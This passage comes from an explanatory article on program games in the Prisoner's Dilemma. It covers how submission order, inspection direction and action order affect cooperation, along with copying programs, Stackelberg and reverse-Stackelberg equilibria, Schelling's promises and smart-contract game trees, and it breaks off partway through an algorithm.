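# Sequential and simultaneous submission in program games: how the order of moves affects cooperation

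## Program games and three kinds of order

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the text of the other player's program and then chooses a move. Game theorists study these games because they give an exact meaning to conditional commitments, such as a commitment to cooperate if the other player does. With such programs, two self-interested players can cooperate even if they meet only once. Whether they do depends partly on who submits first and whether the other player can read that program before submitting their own.

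In a program game, programs choose the actions in an ordinary game, called the base game. The base game here is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The base game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles like this at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about two prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. Caspar Oesterheld, who researches program games at Carnegie Mellon University, described a version with money, which is easier to calculate with, to Filan in the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Two strangers each choose between giving the other person $3 and taking $1 for themselves, and neither cares how much the other gets. Giving counts as cooperating, and taking counts as defecting.

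Each player's payoff is the sum of what they take and what the other player gives them. If one player takes and the other gives, the taker gets 1 + 3 = 4 and the giver gets 0. If both give, each gets 3, and if both take, each gets 1. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

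These four numbers are common in the literature. Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses them too.

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets $3 by cooperating and $4 by defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets $0 by cooperating and $1 by defecting. Defecting pays exactly $1 more in both cases, because Player 1's choice doesn't affect whether the $3 from Player 2 arrives. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for Player 2, so both defect and get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each. To reason this way, each player needs to know only their own payoffs and doesn't have to assume that the other is rational, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

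The argument assumes that the other player's action stays fixed while Player 1 compares the two options. This assumption holds in the ordinary one-shot game, because neither player sees the other's choice before making their own, but it may not hold when programs make the choices.

### From actions to programs

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, defines the program game for the Prisoner's Dilemma as follows. Each player *i* has a set of available programs, PROGᵢ. A program takes the text of the other player's program as its input and returns Cooperate or Defect, possibly with some randomness. If the players choose p₁ and p₂, then player *i* receives

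uᵢ( p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁) )

where uᵢ is the player's payoff in the table above and p₁(p₂) stands for the action that p₁ returns when its input is the text of p₂. So the computer makes two runs, one for each program, and looks up the resulting pair of actions in the table.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two programmers who share a computer. Each must decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each would like the other's space to be open and their own closed, which makes the situation a Prisoner's Dilemma. They give the computer their instructions as programs, and either program may refer to the other's text.

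Each program can read the other's source code, but the players may not have seen it. If both players submit at the same moment, neither has read the other's program while writing, and the programs read each other only when the computer runs them. Oesterheld also gives each program access to its own source code. This is a convenience, since a player can get the same results by writing a program that reproduces its own source code (a "quine").

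Nakayama mentions three things a program can do when given the other program as input: work through it to find out what it will do, ignore it, or fail to produce any output.

A program that ignores its input and always plays the same action is a constant program. There are two of them in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

```
AlwaysCooperate(other):
    return Cooperate

AlwaysDefect(other):
    return Defect
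```

A player who submits a constant program has in effect picked an action. If players could submit only constant programs, the program game would be equivalent to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The copying program, also called the naive FairBot, does use its input:

```
Copy(other):
    return other(Copy)
```

Copy runs the other program, with Copy's own text as the input, and returns the result. Suppose Player 1 has submitted Copy and Player 2 has submitted AlwaysDefect. The computer starts Copy and gives it the text of AlwaysDefect. Copy runs AlwaysDefect on the text of Copy, gets Defect, and returns Defect. In a separate run, the computer starts AlwaysDefect, which also returns Defect. If Player 2 had submitted AlwaysCooperate instead, both programs would have returned Cooperate. Copy works out its action from its own run of the other program, without waiting to see what that program does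 in the actual game. The two runs must give the same result if the programs involve no randomness, but they can differ if the programs flip coins.

A program can also treat the other program as text instead of running it. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the deliberately silly example of a program that cooperates if the fifth character of the other program is an "a".

The definition is still incomplete, because some programs never finish and the payoff table has no row for a player whose program is still running. Any program game therefore needs a non-halting rule, which specifies what counts as played in that case. Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, in which every program stops. Oesterheld either restricts the players to programs that stop or assigns a default action, for instance defection, to those that don't. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's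 Dilemma*, proposes a limit on running time. The choice of rule matters when two copying programs play each other.

### Where the setting comes from

The idea of a player who commits first is much older than the idea of programs that read each other. In 1934, the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published a book, translated into English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011), that describes a market in which one firm, the leader, moves first and the others follow. The leader can predict how the followers will respond and choose accordingly.

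Half a century later, several people independently thought of programs that take each other as input. R. Preston McAfee had the idea in an unpublished 1984 paper. J. V. Howard, at the London School of Economics, learned of that paper only when his own was about to go to print. Howard imagined a tournament in which players can't recognise one another as individuals but receive their opponent's program as data. He credits the idea to the game theorist K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numerical codes for their programs) written on their foreheads. Ariel Rubinstein returned to the setting in a 1998 book, and Tennenholtz did so in the 2004 paper that gave program equilibrium its name. Oesterheld notes that all four found a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else.

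Nigel Howard (a different Howard) had already studied strategies that are conditional on the other player's strategy, and he saw that they can be incompatible. If one player's rule is "do the same as the other" and the other's rule is "do the opposite", no pair of actions satisfies both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he avoided this problem with a strict hierarchy of games, in which a player at one level can respond only to strategies from the level below. Program games have no such hierarchy. Any program can take any other as input, which is also why some pairs never finish running.

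Oesterheld connected the two histories in his conversation with Filan. When a follower can observe a leader's commitment, the transparency is one-way. Economists have studied that case far more than mutual transparency, in which each side's program has access to the other's.

### Submission, inspection, action

"First" and "second" can mean three different things in a program game, and arguments about who benefits from going first go wrong if they switch between these meanings.

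Submission order concerns the players and depends on who fixes a program first and whether the other player sees it before choosing. For example, an auctioneer who publishes the algorithm that will allocate radio frequencies, and only then invites bids, has submitted first. The auctioneer is the leader and the bidders are followers. In game theory, submissions are simultaneous if neither player sees the other's program before choosing, even if they choose at different times. If one player seals a program in an envelope on Monday and the other writes theirs on Tuesday without opening it, the second player knows no more than if they had also written on Monday.

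Inspection direction is which program reads or runs the other when the computer executes them. Two constant programs don't inspect each other, but when Copy meets AlwaysDefect, Copy inspects its opponent and AlwaysDefect doesn't. In an example from Howard, hardware sets the direction. Some programs run on fast computers and others on slow ones, all have the same fixed time before each game, and a fast program can always calculate what a slow one will do. The fast program then plays the move it predicts the slow one will make. This doesn't require anyone to submit earlier than anyone else. Howard also imagines that a slow program's author already has a listing of the fast one, which adds a submission order to the inspection direction.

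Action order is the order of moves in the base game. The standard example is David Hume's two farmers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as an early Prisoner's Dilemma. The farmers, here called Anna and Ben, each need the other's help with the harvest. Anna's corn is ripe today and Ben's will be ripe tomorrow, so Ben has to decide today whether to help Anna, and Anna has to decide tomorrow, after seeing what Ben did, whether to help him. This example involves no programs. The standard program game has no action order, because Tennenholtz assumes that the chosen actions take effect in parallel, however long the programs took to choose them.

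The first farmer to submit a program can also be the last to act. Suppose Anna has a machine that does her field work. On the evening before her harvest, she installs a program in it that she can't change afterwards, and shows Ben the code. The program will send the machine to Ben's field the day after her harvest if he has helped her on harvest day, and otherwise leave it in the shed. Ben reads the code and then chooses his own program for harvest day. Anna's program could just register whether he turned up, without inspecting his program.

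### Equilibrium with and without a leader

When the players submit simultaneously, the usual solution is Nash equilibrium: a combination of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. In the base game, mutual defection is the only one. Applied to programs, it goes by the name of program equilibrium. The pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if Player 1 has no other program q with

u₁( q(p₂), p₂(q) ) > u₁( p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁) )

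and Player 2 has no such program either. Two copies of AlwaysDefect pass this test. Against AlwaysDefect a player can get 1 or 0, depending on the action their program returns, and they already have 1. Two copies of AlwaysCooperate fail it, because either player could switch to AlwaysDefect and go from 3 to 4.

The program q appears twice on the left-hand side of the inequality. If Player 1 switches programs, Player 1's action and the input to Player 2's program may both change, and Player 2's program can then return a different action. Defection dominates cooperation as an action when the other player's action is held fixed, but it doesn't follow that AlwaysDefect dominates every other program.

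Sequential submission needs a different concept, because the follower sees the leader's program before choosing its own. The follower therefore has a plan that specifies a reply to each program the leader might submit. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, this plan must give a best reply to every possible leader program, including those the leader doesn't submit, and the leader's program must be the best one given the plan. This rules out threats to answer some programs in ways that would hurt the follower itself. Nash equilibrium allows such threats against programs the leader doesn't submit, because it only requires the follower's plan to give a best reply to the program the leader does submit.

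One finds these equilibria by working backwards. Suppose the players may use only the two constant programs, and Player 1 is the leader.

1. Start with the follower. If the leader has submitted AlwaysCooperate, the follower gets 3 from AlwaysCooperate and 4 from AlwaysDefect. If the leader has submitted AlwaysDefect, the follower gets 0 from AlwaysCooperate and 1 from AlwaysDefect. The follower submits AlwaysDefect either way.
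2. Now the leader, who can foresee this. Submitting AlwaysCooperate will bring 0 and submitting AlwaysDefect will bring 1. The leader submits AlwaysDefect.

Both players get 1, as in the simultaneous game. Hume's farmers, who have no programs, fail to cooperate through the same two steps of reasoning. Anna will do better tomorrow by staying at home, whatever Ben does today. Ben can see that, so he stays at home today.

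This kind of reasoning yields a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits and a follower observes the commitment and makes the best available reply. Game theorists defined subgame perfection long after 1934, and the economist Eric Maskin says, in a comment that the publisher prints with von Stackelberg's book, that the leadership model anticipated it.

In the example, the leader gained nothing by publishing first because its program was constant. The follower was responding to a fixed action, and defecting against a fixed action always gives a payoff one higher than cooperating. If the leader submits Copy instead, its action is not fixed.

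## How the first program submitted can make cooperation the second player's best reply

Suppose the leader publishes Copy, and the follower reads it before submitting a program, q. The computer runs q on the text of Copy twice, once within Copy to determine the leader's move and once to determine the follower's. If q doesn't use randomness, both runs give the same result, so the players either both cooperate or both defect.

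That leaves the follower with two of the four outcomes in the payoff table. The follower gets 3 if q cooperates with Copy and 1 if q defects, but cannot both take $1 and receive the leader's $3. The best reply is therefore a program that cooperates with Copy, and the simplest one is AlwaysCooperate.

Flipping coins doesn't get the follower any further. If q cooperates with Copy with probability p, the follower receives the leader's $3 with probability p and takes $1 with probability 1 − p. The expected payoff is

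3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

which is highest when p = 1. A program that never finishes is no better. Copy would never finish either, because it has to run q to the end, and if unfinished programs count as defecting, both players get 1.

The leader can work all this out in advance and compare Copy with the two constant programs.

| Leader submits | Follower's best reply | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
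| AlwaysCooperate | defect | 0 | 4 |
| AlwaysDefect | defect | 1 | 1 |
| Copy | cooperate | 3 | 3 |

A leader who foresees these replies submits Copy. If the leader has only these three programs to choose from, every subgame perfect equilibrium ends in mutual cooperation. (With a larger choice, some programs that randomise bring the leader more than 3.)

Cooperating still costs the follower $1, as it does in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Giving up $1 is worthwhile if it raises the probability of receiving the other player's $3 by more than one third. Cooperating doesn't raise that probability in the ordinary game, but against Copy it raises the probability from 0 to 1. The follower would therefore have good reason to cooperate even if Copy were much less reliable.

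In a February 2026 interview with Filan, Oesterheld said that the player who submits first can publish a program that runs the second player's program and copies its action. The second player would then be "incentivized to cooperate", because the first program cooperates only if the second one does. Oesterheld raised this case to explain why such an obvious program isn't enough when both players submit at once, and he didn't discuss what the sequential version assumes.

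Game theorists call the result a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader commits to a rule that gives an action for each thing the follower might do, rather than to a single action as in an ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, show how both arise in games with smart contracts, which are programs that act on a player's behalf on a blockchain. If one player can deploy a contract, the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium. If a second player can then deploy one too, and the first contract can depend on the second, the outcome is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium.

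In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a leader who commits to an action ends up in mutual defection. Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan (2019), in *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game*, therefore propose a leader who announces how they will react and lets the follower act first. This leader will defect if the follower defects, and will cooperate with a stated probability if the follower cooperates. If that probability is 1, the leader follows the same rule as Copy. The scheme can also work without computers. In one of the paper's applications, the leader is an official who may take bribes and the follower is a government that pays wage bonuses to discourage bribery.

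### What the argument depends on

The leader must publish the program before the follower replies and be unable to withdraw it. The computer must run the program as written. The follower must understand the program and care only about their own payoff.

Suppose the leader keeps the program secret. The follower may guess that it is Copy and submit AlwaysCooperate, but then the leader would do better with AlwaysDefect, which gets 4 against AlwaysCooperate, while Copy gets 3. A follower who anticipates this won't submit AlwaysCooperate.

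Letting the second player see the first program imperfectly might be as bad for cooperation as hiding it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second mover observes eliminates the first mover's advantage. His models are about actions, but the reasoning also applies to a follower who submits a constant program. If the follower is certain that the leader has submitted Copy, they will attribute any sign of AlwaysDefect to a faulty signal and cooperate anyway. The leader can then switch to AlwaysDefect and get 4. A fee for looking has a similar effect, because a follower who is already certain won't pay even a cent to check.

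Other economists have found Bagwell's result less robust than it looks. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that it depends on considering only equilibria in which nobody randomises. The game also has an equilibrium with randomisation, which is close to the Stackelberg one when the noise is small. The experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, object that hardly anyone is completely certain what another person has done without looking. Even slight doubt gives the follower a reason to look, which gives the leader a reason to commit.

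Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also model a follower who observes the leader's choice with probability p and otherwise has to guess. In their example of two competing firms, the leader keeps the whole advantage if p is at least three quarters. The Prisoner's Dilemma requires less. Suppose the leader can choose only Copy or a constant program, and a follower who can't see the choice trusts that it is Copy and submits AlwaysCooperate. Copy brings the leader 3. AlwaysDefect brings 1 if the follower sees it and 4 if not, which averages

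p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

Copy is at least as good if p is one third or more. Because published code is easier to observe than a rival firm's output, noise is probably not the most serious threat to the argument.

Cooperation is harder to secure if the leader can still change the program, because once the follower has submitted AlwaysCooperate, swapping Copy for AlwaysDefect raises the leader's payoff from 3 to 4. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) gives a general model of partial commitment, in which the leader publicly rules out some options and then both players choose at the same time, the leader from what remains. If the leader keeps Copy and AlwaysDefect, a follower who submits AlwaysCooperate will get 0. If the leader keeps Copy and AlwaysCooperate, the same follower gets 3 whichever one the leader picks. A follower who defects gets only 1, because the leader will pick Copy. So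 the leader doesn't have to commit to a single program, as long as they give up the ones that would exploit a cooperative follower.

Smart contracts can bind a leader in this way. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach explain that anyone can inspect a contract's state at any time, and that a contract can commit its owner to moves that will be against the owner's interest when the time comes. A leader who only makes an announcement needs some other reason to keep to it. Babajanyan and colleagues suggest loss of prestige, which would have to outweigh the $1 the leader gains by cheating. They also consider repeated dealings. If the follower punishes a deception by defecting in one later round, and the leader defects in that round too, the leader gets 4 + 1 = 5 over the two rounds instead of the 6 they would have got by being honest. This works only if the players don't know which round is the last,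 since nobody can punish a deception in the last round.

AlwaysCooperate is a best reply to Copy, but it is risky because it would also cooperate with any program the leader substituted. A safer program cooperates if the text it receives matches the text of Copy and defects otherwise. The follower still gets 3 against Copy with this program, and gets 1 instead of 0 if the leader has switched to AlwaysDefect.

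Even if the leader is honest, the computer has to treat the two runs of q alike. If q could read a clock, or detect in some other way that Copy was running it, the follower could write a program that cooperates in Copy's run and defects in its own, giving the follower 4 and the leader 0. Copy gives q the same input that q receives in its own run, so without such help q can't tell the two runs apart. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes more elaborate programs for games with several players, in which a simulated program also can't tell that it is in a simulation.

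A time limit could create the same kind of opening. Copy needs slightly longer than q, because it must run q and then return the result. A follower could therefore write a program that defects just before the limit, so that Copy runs out of time. If unfinished programs count as defecting, both players get 1 and the follower gains nothing. If they counted as cooperating, the follower would get 4.

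Copy is two lines long, and a programmer can see at once what it does. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the leader's program is instead something like a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything about its output. A follower who takes the leader's program for a constant one will defect, and both players will get $1, even if the program is equivalent to Copy. But the follower can have good reason to cooperate without being sure that the program copies. If they think it copies with probability r and is otherwise constant, cooperating raises their chance of receiving $3 by r, so they should cooperate if r is above one third.

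The second player can also test the first program by running it on AlwaysCooperate and AlwaysDefect before submitting anything. If the program doesn't use randomness, the second player then knows how it will respond to each of them, even without understanding how it works.

Cooperation can be the follower's best reply even if the follower is spiteful. Suppose the follower counts each dollar the leader gets as a loss of w dollars. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 − 3w to the follower and mutual defection 1 − w, so cooperation is better as long as w is below 1. At w = 1, the follower cares only about the difference between the two players' payoffs. Copy makes those payoffs equal whatever the follower does, so the follower is indifferent and may defect.

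### Why the programs finish running

When Copy meets AlwaysCooperate, the computation ends quickly because AlwaysCooperate returns its action without running anything. AlwaysCooperate doesn't need to compute what Copy will do, because the follower worked that out by reading Copy before submitting.

A similar problem arises in a simpler model, where players choose rules instead of programs, if both players' rules are conditional. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, imagine two people who each decide to go on vacation if and only if the other goes. The rules don't determine what happens, because they are consistent with both people going and with both staying at home. If one person instead decides to go unconditionally, the other's rule means that both go. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1956 that a bargainer must commit to a conditional choice, but,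 as Bastianello and Ismail note, he left it somewhat unclear whether the players move in sequence or simultaneously. If they move in sequence, the second player can make an unconditional choice and still respond to the first player's rule.

The programs can still loop when they are submitted in sequence. If the follower also submits Copy, each program runs the other forever. If unfinished programs count as defecting, the follower then gets 1 instead of 3. A follower who has read the leader's program has no reason to do this, but one who uses the same program for every opponent might. A small change to the follower's program would prevent the loop. According to a result in Oesterheld's 2022 note, two copying programs cooperate if just one of them sometimes cooperates without running the other.

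### Tit for tat and the game played in turns

Copy resembles tit for tat, a strategy for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma many times with the same opponent. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld called the copying idea "instantaneous tit-for-tat" in the interview with Filan, because the response comes within a single game.

Tit for tat responds one round late, so it can influence only an opponent who expects another round. Defecting against it gains $1 now but loses $3 in the next round, if there is one, so defecting doesn't pay if the players have a better than one-in-three chance of meeting again after each round. Copy works even if the players will never meet again, but the follower has to know about it in advance, whereas an opponent of tit for tat can learn the pattern by playing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,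 the political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose computer tournaments made tit for tat famous, thought that it did well partly because other players could easily predict it.

Tit for tat also has an opening move, whereas Copy can't return anything until the other program has returned something. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solves this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability, which he compares to tit for tat's first round.

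In a Prisoner's Dilemma played in turns, the second player can copy the first player's move without a program, just by watching. In Hume's example of the two farmers, Ben decides first and Anna second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four plans Anna could have. With the payoffs used here, they lead to these results, with Ben's payoff listed first.

| | Anna always helps | Anna never helps | Anna does what Ben did | Anna does the opposite |
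|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben helps** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ben stays at home** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |

If Ben could count on Anna to do what he did, he would help her, because he would get 3 instead of 1. But once he has helped, she does better by staying at home. Even if she tells him beforehand that she intends to return the favour, he has no reason to expect her to do so, because she would still gain by staying at home. In the table's only Nash equilibrium, Ben stays at home and Anna never helps.

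If Anna installs the program in her machine and shows Ben the code, she has picked the third column before he picks a row. She would still gain by keeping the machine in the shed after he has helped, but she can no longer do so, so Ben can count on her help in return.

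## Whether the player who submits second can reward the first

With Copy, the first player's program rewards the second player for cooperating. The second player, who reads the first player's program before submitting, can only promise to answer a cooperative program with cooperation. If the first player believes this promise and submits AlwaysCooperate, the second player gets 4 by defecting and only 3 by keeping the promise. A first player who foresees this submits AlwaysDefect, and both players get 1.

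A promise by the follower to submit a particular program makes no difference. Suppose the follower promises to submit Copy, which would cooperate with AlwaysCooperate. Once the leader has submitted AlwaysCooperate, the follower can still submit AlwaysDefect instead and get a higher payoff.

A follower's empty promise to reward AlwaysCooperate cannot be part of a Nash equilibrium, so it cannot be part of a subgame-perfect one either. If the promise works, the leader submits AlwaysCooperate, and the follower then gets 3 for keeping the promise or 4 for breaking it. An empty threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium because nobody has to carry it out if it works.

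### What makes a promise credible

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) treats promising as a power that people may or may not have. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations, because a company that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money or signing contracts. According to Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the cooperative game theory that dominated the 1950s had assumed away the problem of whether people can make binding promises. Schelling's book helped lead Reinhard Selten, who later defined subgame perfect equilibrium, to study such problems.

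One of Schelling's examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. If the players act in turn, the one who acts second must be able to make a promise. If only one of them can, they can agree that the other will act first. The promise also has to be conditional. In the farmers' game, where Ben acts first, if Anna bound herself to help him whatever he did, he would stay at home and get 4, and she would get 0.

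Schelling distinguishes between fixing an action, which has the same effect as moving first, and fixing a reaction. A threat fixes a reaction, and he calls it "a commitment to a strategy for second move". Anna's rule of doing what Ben did also fixes a reaction. It contains a promise to help if he helps and what looks like a threat to stay at home if he doesn't. Only the promise has to bind her. If Ben stays at home, she would do the same anyway, because she gets 1 by staying and 0 by helping. Schelling calls such an announcement a warning.

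This affects who can safely have the power to cancel Anna's program. Schelling suggests defining a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release. Ben would still help Anna if he could cancel her program, because he would have no reason to do so. If Anna could cancel it herself, she would do so as soon as he had helped.

Schelling also models a commitment as a penalty that players attach to their own choices. The penalty doesn't have to make cheating impossible, only to be larger than the gain from breaking the commitment. Anna gains $1 by staying at home after Ben has helped. If she then forfeits a $2 deposit, she gets $4 − $2 = $2 by cheating and $3 by keeping her word. A 50-cent deposit is too small, because she would still get $3.50 by cheating.

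Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, describe how players could use smart contracts to make promises about investments. Each player deploys a contract that specifies how much they will invest depending on what the others invest, and deposits the money in it. The contract can then pay without further approval from its owner. Gudmundsson and Hougaard call a reaction "safe" if it guarantees a player at least what they could secure by choosing an action on their own. Unlike a promise to help unconditionally, Anna's rule is safe, since it gives her 3 if Ben helps and 1 if he doesn't, and she could secure no more than 1 without it.

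### Publishing the reward first

Anna's reward is credible if Ben sees her program before he decides, but then she is the leader, even though she acts second. Someone who describes this as the second player rewarding the first is referring to the order of actions, not the order of submission.

The literature uses "leader" and "follower" inconsistently. Gudmundsson and Hougaard describe games in which a "follower" commits to a reaction and so influences the "leader's" choice of action. Their follower acts second but commits first, and is therefore a leader in the sense used here. Averboukh (2014), in *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers*, uses the words as they are used here, with a leader who commits to an "incentive strategy" that the follower knows when choosing.

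*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) varies the order in which the players commit but keeps the order in which they act fixed. A sender, who knows something the receiver doesn't, always sends a message, and the receiver always takes the final action. Before that, either player may publish a binding payment scheme first, and the other responds with their own. If the receiver publishes first, the player who acts last has committed first, as Anna does with her machine.

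### Making the other player promise

Now suppose that Ben submits first and also acts first. Anna reads his program before she submits hers, so she really is the second submitter. Her program takes Ben's action as its input and returns her own. Ben could submit this:

```
HelpIfPromised(anna):
    if anna(Cooperate) == Cooperate:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

Before deciding whether to help, Ben's program runs Anna's program to find out what it would do if he helped. If it would help him in return, he helps, and both get 3. If it would stay at home, he stays at home too, and Anna gets at most 1. Her best reply is therefore a program that helps if Ben helps. Anna, who submits second, now rewards Ben for helping, and the reward is credible because she has committed to it before his program decides.

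This arrangement needs two binding programs. If Ben committed to helping without his program, Anna would have no reason to bind herself. If Anna submits no program and decides on the day, Ben's program has nothing to check, and she will stay at home whatever he does.

Schelling anticipated this tactic. A player who has to act first can't respond to the other player's action, but can respond to a promise about it instead. The first player can demand that the other promise in advance how they will behave, and threaten to do something unwelcome if they refuse. Ben uses his program to make such a demand, and threatens to stay at home if it isn't met.

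Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, illustrate conditions of this kind with the letters of last resort. Each incoming British prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine a prime minister who announces that Britain will order no retaliation if its enemies order none, and will otherwise attack first. This condition concerns orders the enemies have given but not yet carried out. The commitment works only if each side knows the other's orders, so the letters can't stay secret.

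Ben's program also needs a reliable way to recognise a promise. It can run Anna's program, provided that her program stops and takes only Ben's action as input. In general, no program can work out what every other program will do. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that a contract can avoid this difficulty by requiring one exact text and checking whether the other player has submitted it. This is easy for Ben because he submits first, so he can publish the text he wants with his own program and Anna can copy it.

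The same pair of roles appears in Nigel Howard's hierarchy of conditional strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an equilibrium in which one player imitates the other, and the other cooperates only with an imitator. (Ben's program is a little more lenient, because it also cooperates with someone who always cooperates.) The entry gives two reasons to doubt that this equilibrium tells rational players what to do. The equilibrium doesn't determine who takes which role, and neither player has a reason to expect the other to carry out an intention when they would gain by abandoning it. Sequential submission resolves both problems if the programs are binding. Ben submits first and demands imitation, which leaves Anna to imitate, and neither can change their program afterwards.

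Something similar happens when both players act simultaneously and the leader has submitted Copy. Schelling says that a Prisoner's Dilemma with simultaneous actions requires a pair of promises. Copy is a conditional promise, and AlwaysCooperate is the other promise because the follower can't withdraw it once it is submitted.

### Contracts as cuts in a game tree

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's model covers all these cases. It starts from a game tree, which shows the players' possible moves in the order they make them. This is the tree for the farmers, with Ben's payoff listed first.

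```
Ben helps
    Anna helps            3, 3
    Anna stays at home    0, 4
Ben stays at home
    Anna helps            4, 0
    Anna stays at home    1, 1
```

There are infinitely many possible contracts, but the other player only needs to know which moves a contract rules out. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach therefore represent each contract as a cut, which removes some of its owner's branches from the tree. A cut must leave at least one move at every point that the players can still reach. If a player can't tell two points apart, the cut must remove the same moves at both. A contract that removes nothing is the same as no contract.

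Suppose only Anna can deploy a contract, and she does so before Ben acts. She has one choice to make if he helps and another if he stays at home. In each case she can keep both moves, remove helping, or remove staying at home, so she has 3 × 3 = 9 possible cuts. We can find the best one by adding a new starting point where she chooses among the nine resulting trees, then solving the enlarged tree by working backwards.

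- Four cuts leave her staying at home whatever Ben does. He stays at home, and she gets 1.
- Three cuts make her help him if he stays at home. He does so, and she gets 0.
- The remaining two make her help if he has helped, and leave her staying at home if he hasn't. He helps, and she gets 3.

One of the two successful cuts removes only her option to stay at home after Ben has helped. The other also removes her option to help after he has stayed at home, which she wouldn't have taken anyway. This fits Schelling's distinction between promises and warnings, since she has to bind herself to keep her promise to help if Ben helps, but carrying out her warning to stay at home if he does is already in her interest.

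If only Ben can deploy a contract, he has three possible cuts: removing helping, removing staying at home, or removing nothing. If he removes staying at home, he gets 0, because Anna then takes advantage of his help. The other two cuts give him 1. He has nothing to make his action depend on, because Anna hasn't acted or submitted anything.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's result that a single contract produces a Stackelberg equilibrium also applies to the farmers' game. With Anna as leader, however, that equilibrium is cooperative, because she sees Ben's action before choosing her own. Her strategies therefore include rules such as "do what he did", and a single contract is enough to commit her to that rule.

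Two contracts, one for the leader and then one for the follower, produce a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader's contract is submitted first but can depend on the follower's, because we add the contracts to the game tree in the opposite order. If Ben is the leader, we first enlarge the original tree with Anna's nine cuts, then put Ben's contract on top of the larger tree. His decision about helping appears nine times in that tree, once for each contract Anna might deploy, and he can choose separately which branch to remove each time.

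Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, write Cⁱ(G) for the game G with a contract for player *i* added at the top, so C^Ben(C^Anna(G)) is the game in which Ben deploys first and Anna second.

Ben has three options in each of nine places, which gives him 3⁹ = 19,683 possible contracts, although the game has only four outcomes. One contract that works removes his option to stay at home wherever Anna's contract guarantees that she will return his help. Everywhere else, it removes his option to help. This has the same effect as HelpIfPromised. Anna gets 3 if she deploys a contract with that guarantee and at most 1 if she doesn't.

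### Which outcomes the leader can bring about

For games in which players can see all earlier moves, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give an algorithm that finds the answer without building the enlarged tree or checking all 19,683 contracts. Landis and Schwartzbach restate the algorithm for two players and use it to test whether contracts change a game's outcome at all. The algorithm finds the set of outcomes that the leader can bring about, called the inducible region. From here on, the leader's payoff comes first in each pair.

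The algorithm uses one operation. For two sets of outcomes A and B,

threaten(A, B) = { x in A : at least one y in B is worse for the follower than x }

The leader can get the follower to accept x by making y the alternative.

The algorithm works from the ends of the tree back to the start. At an end point, the inducible region is the outcome there. At a branching point with two branches, let I₁ and I₂ be the regions already found for the branches, and let L be the set of outcomes still possible from that point.

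- If the leader moves at this point, the region is I₁ ∪ I₂ ∪ threaten(L, I₁ ∪ I₂). The leader can take either branch. The leader can also demand any outcome in L that the follower prefers to something the leader can already bring about, because the follower can use a contract to commit to their part of it.
- If the follower moves at this point, the region is threaten(I₁, I₂) ∪ threaten(I₂, I₁). The follower chooses the branch, so the leader can obtain an outcome on one branch only by holding out something worse on the other.

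For each part of the tree, the original version keeps a set S of outcomes the leader can induce and a set T of outcomes the two players can reach together. L is the union of the T sets for the two branches. At the follower's branching points, the original also uses T, while the restatement uses only the inducible outcomes. The two versions give the same answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose first that the leader also acts first, as Ben does when he submits HelpIfPromised.

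1. If the leader cooperates, the follower chooses between (3, 3) and (0, 4). The follower prefers 4 to 3, so the region is {(0, 4)}.
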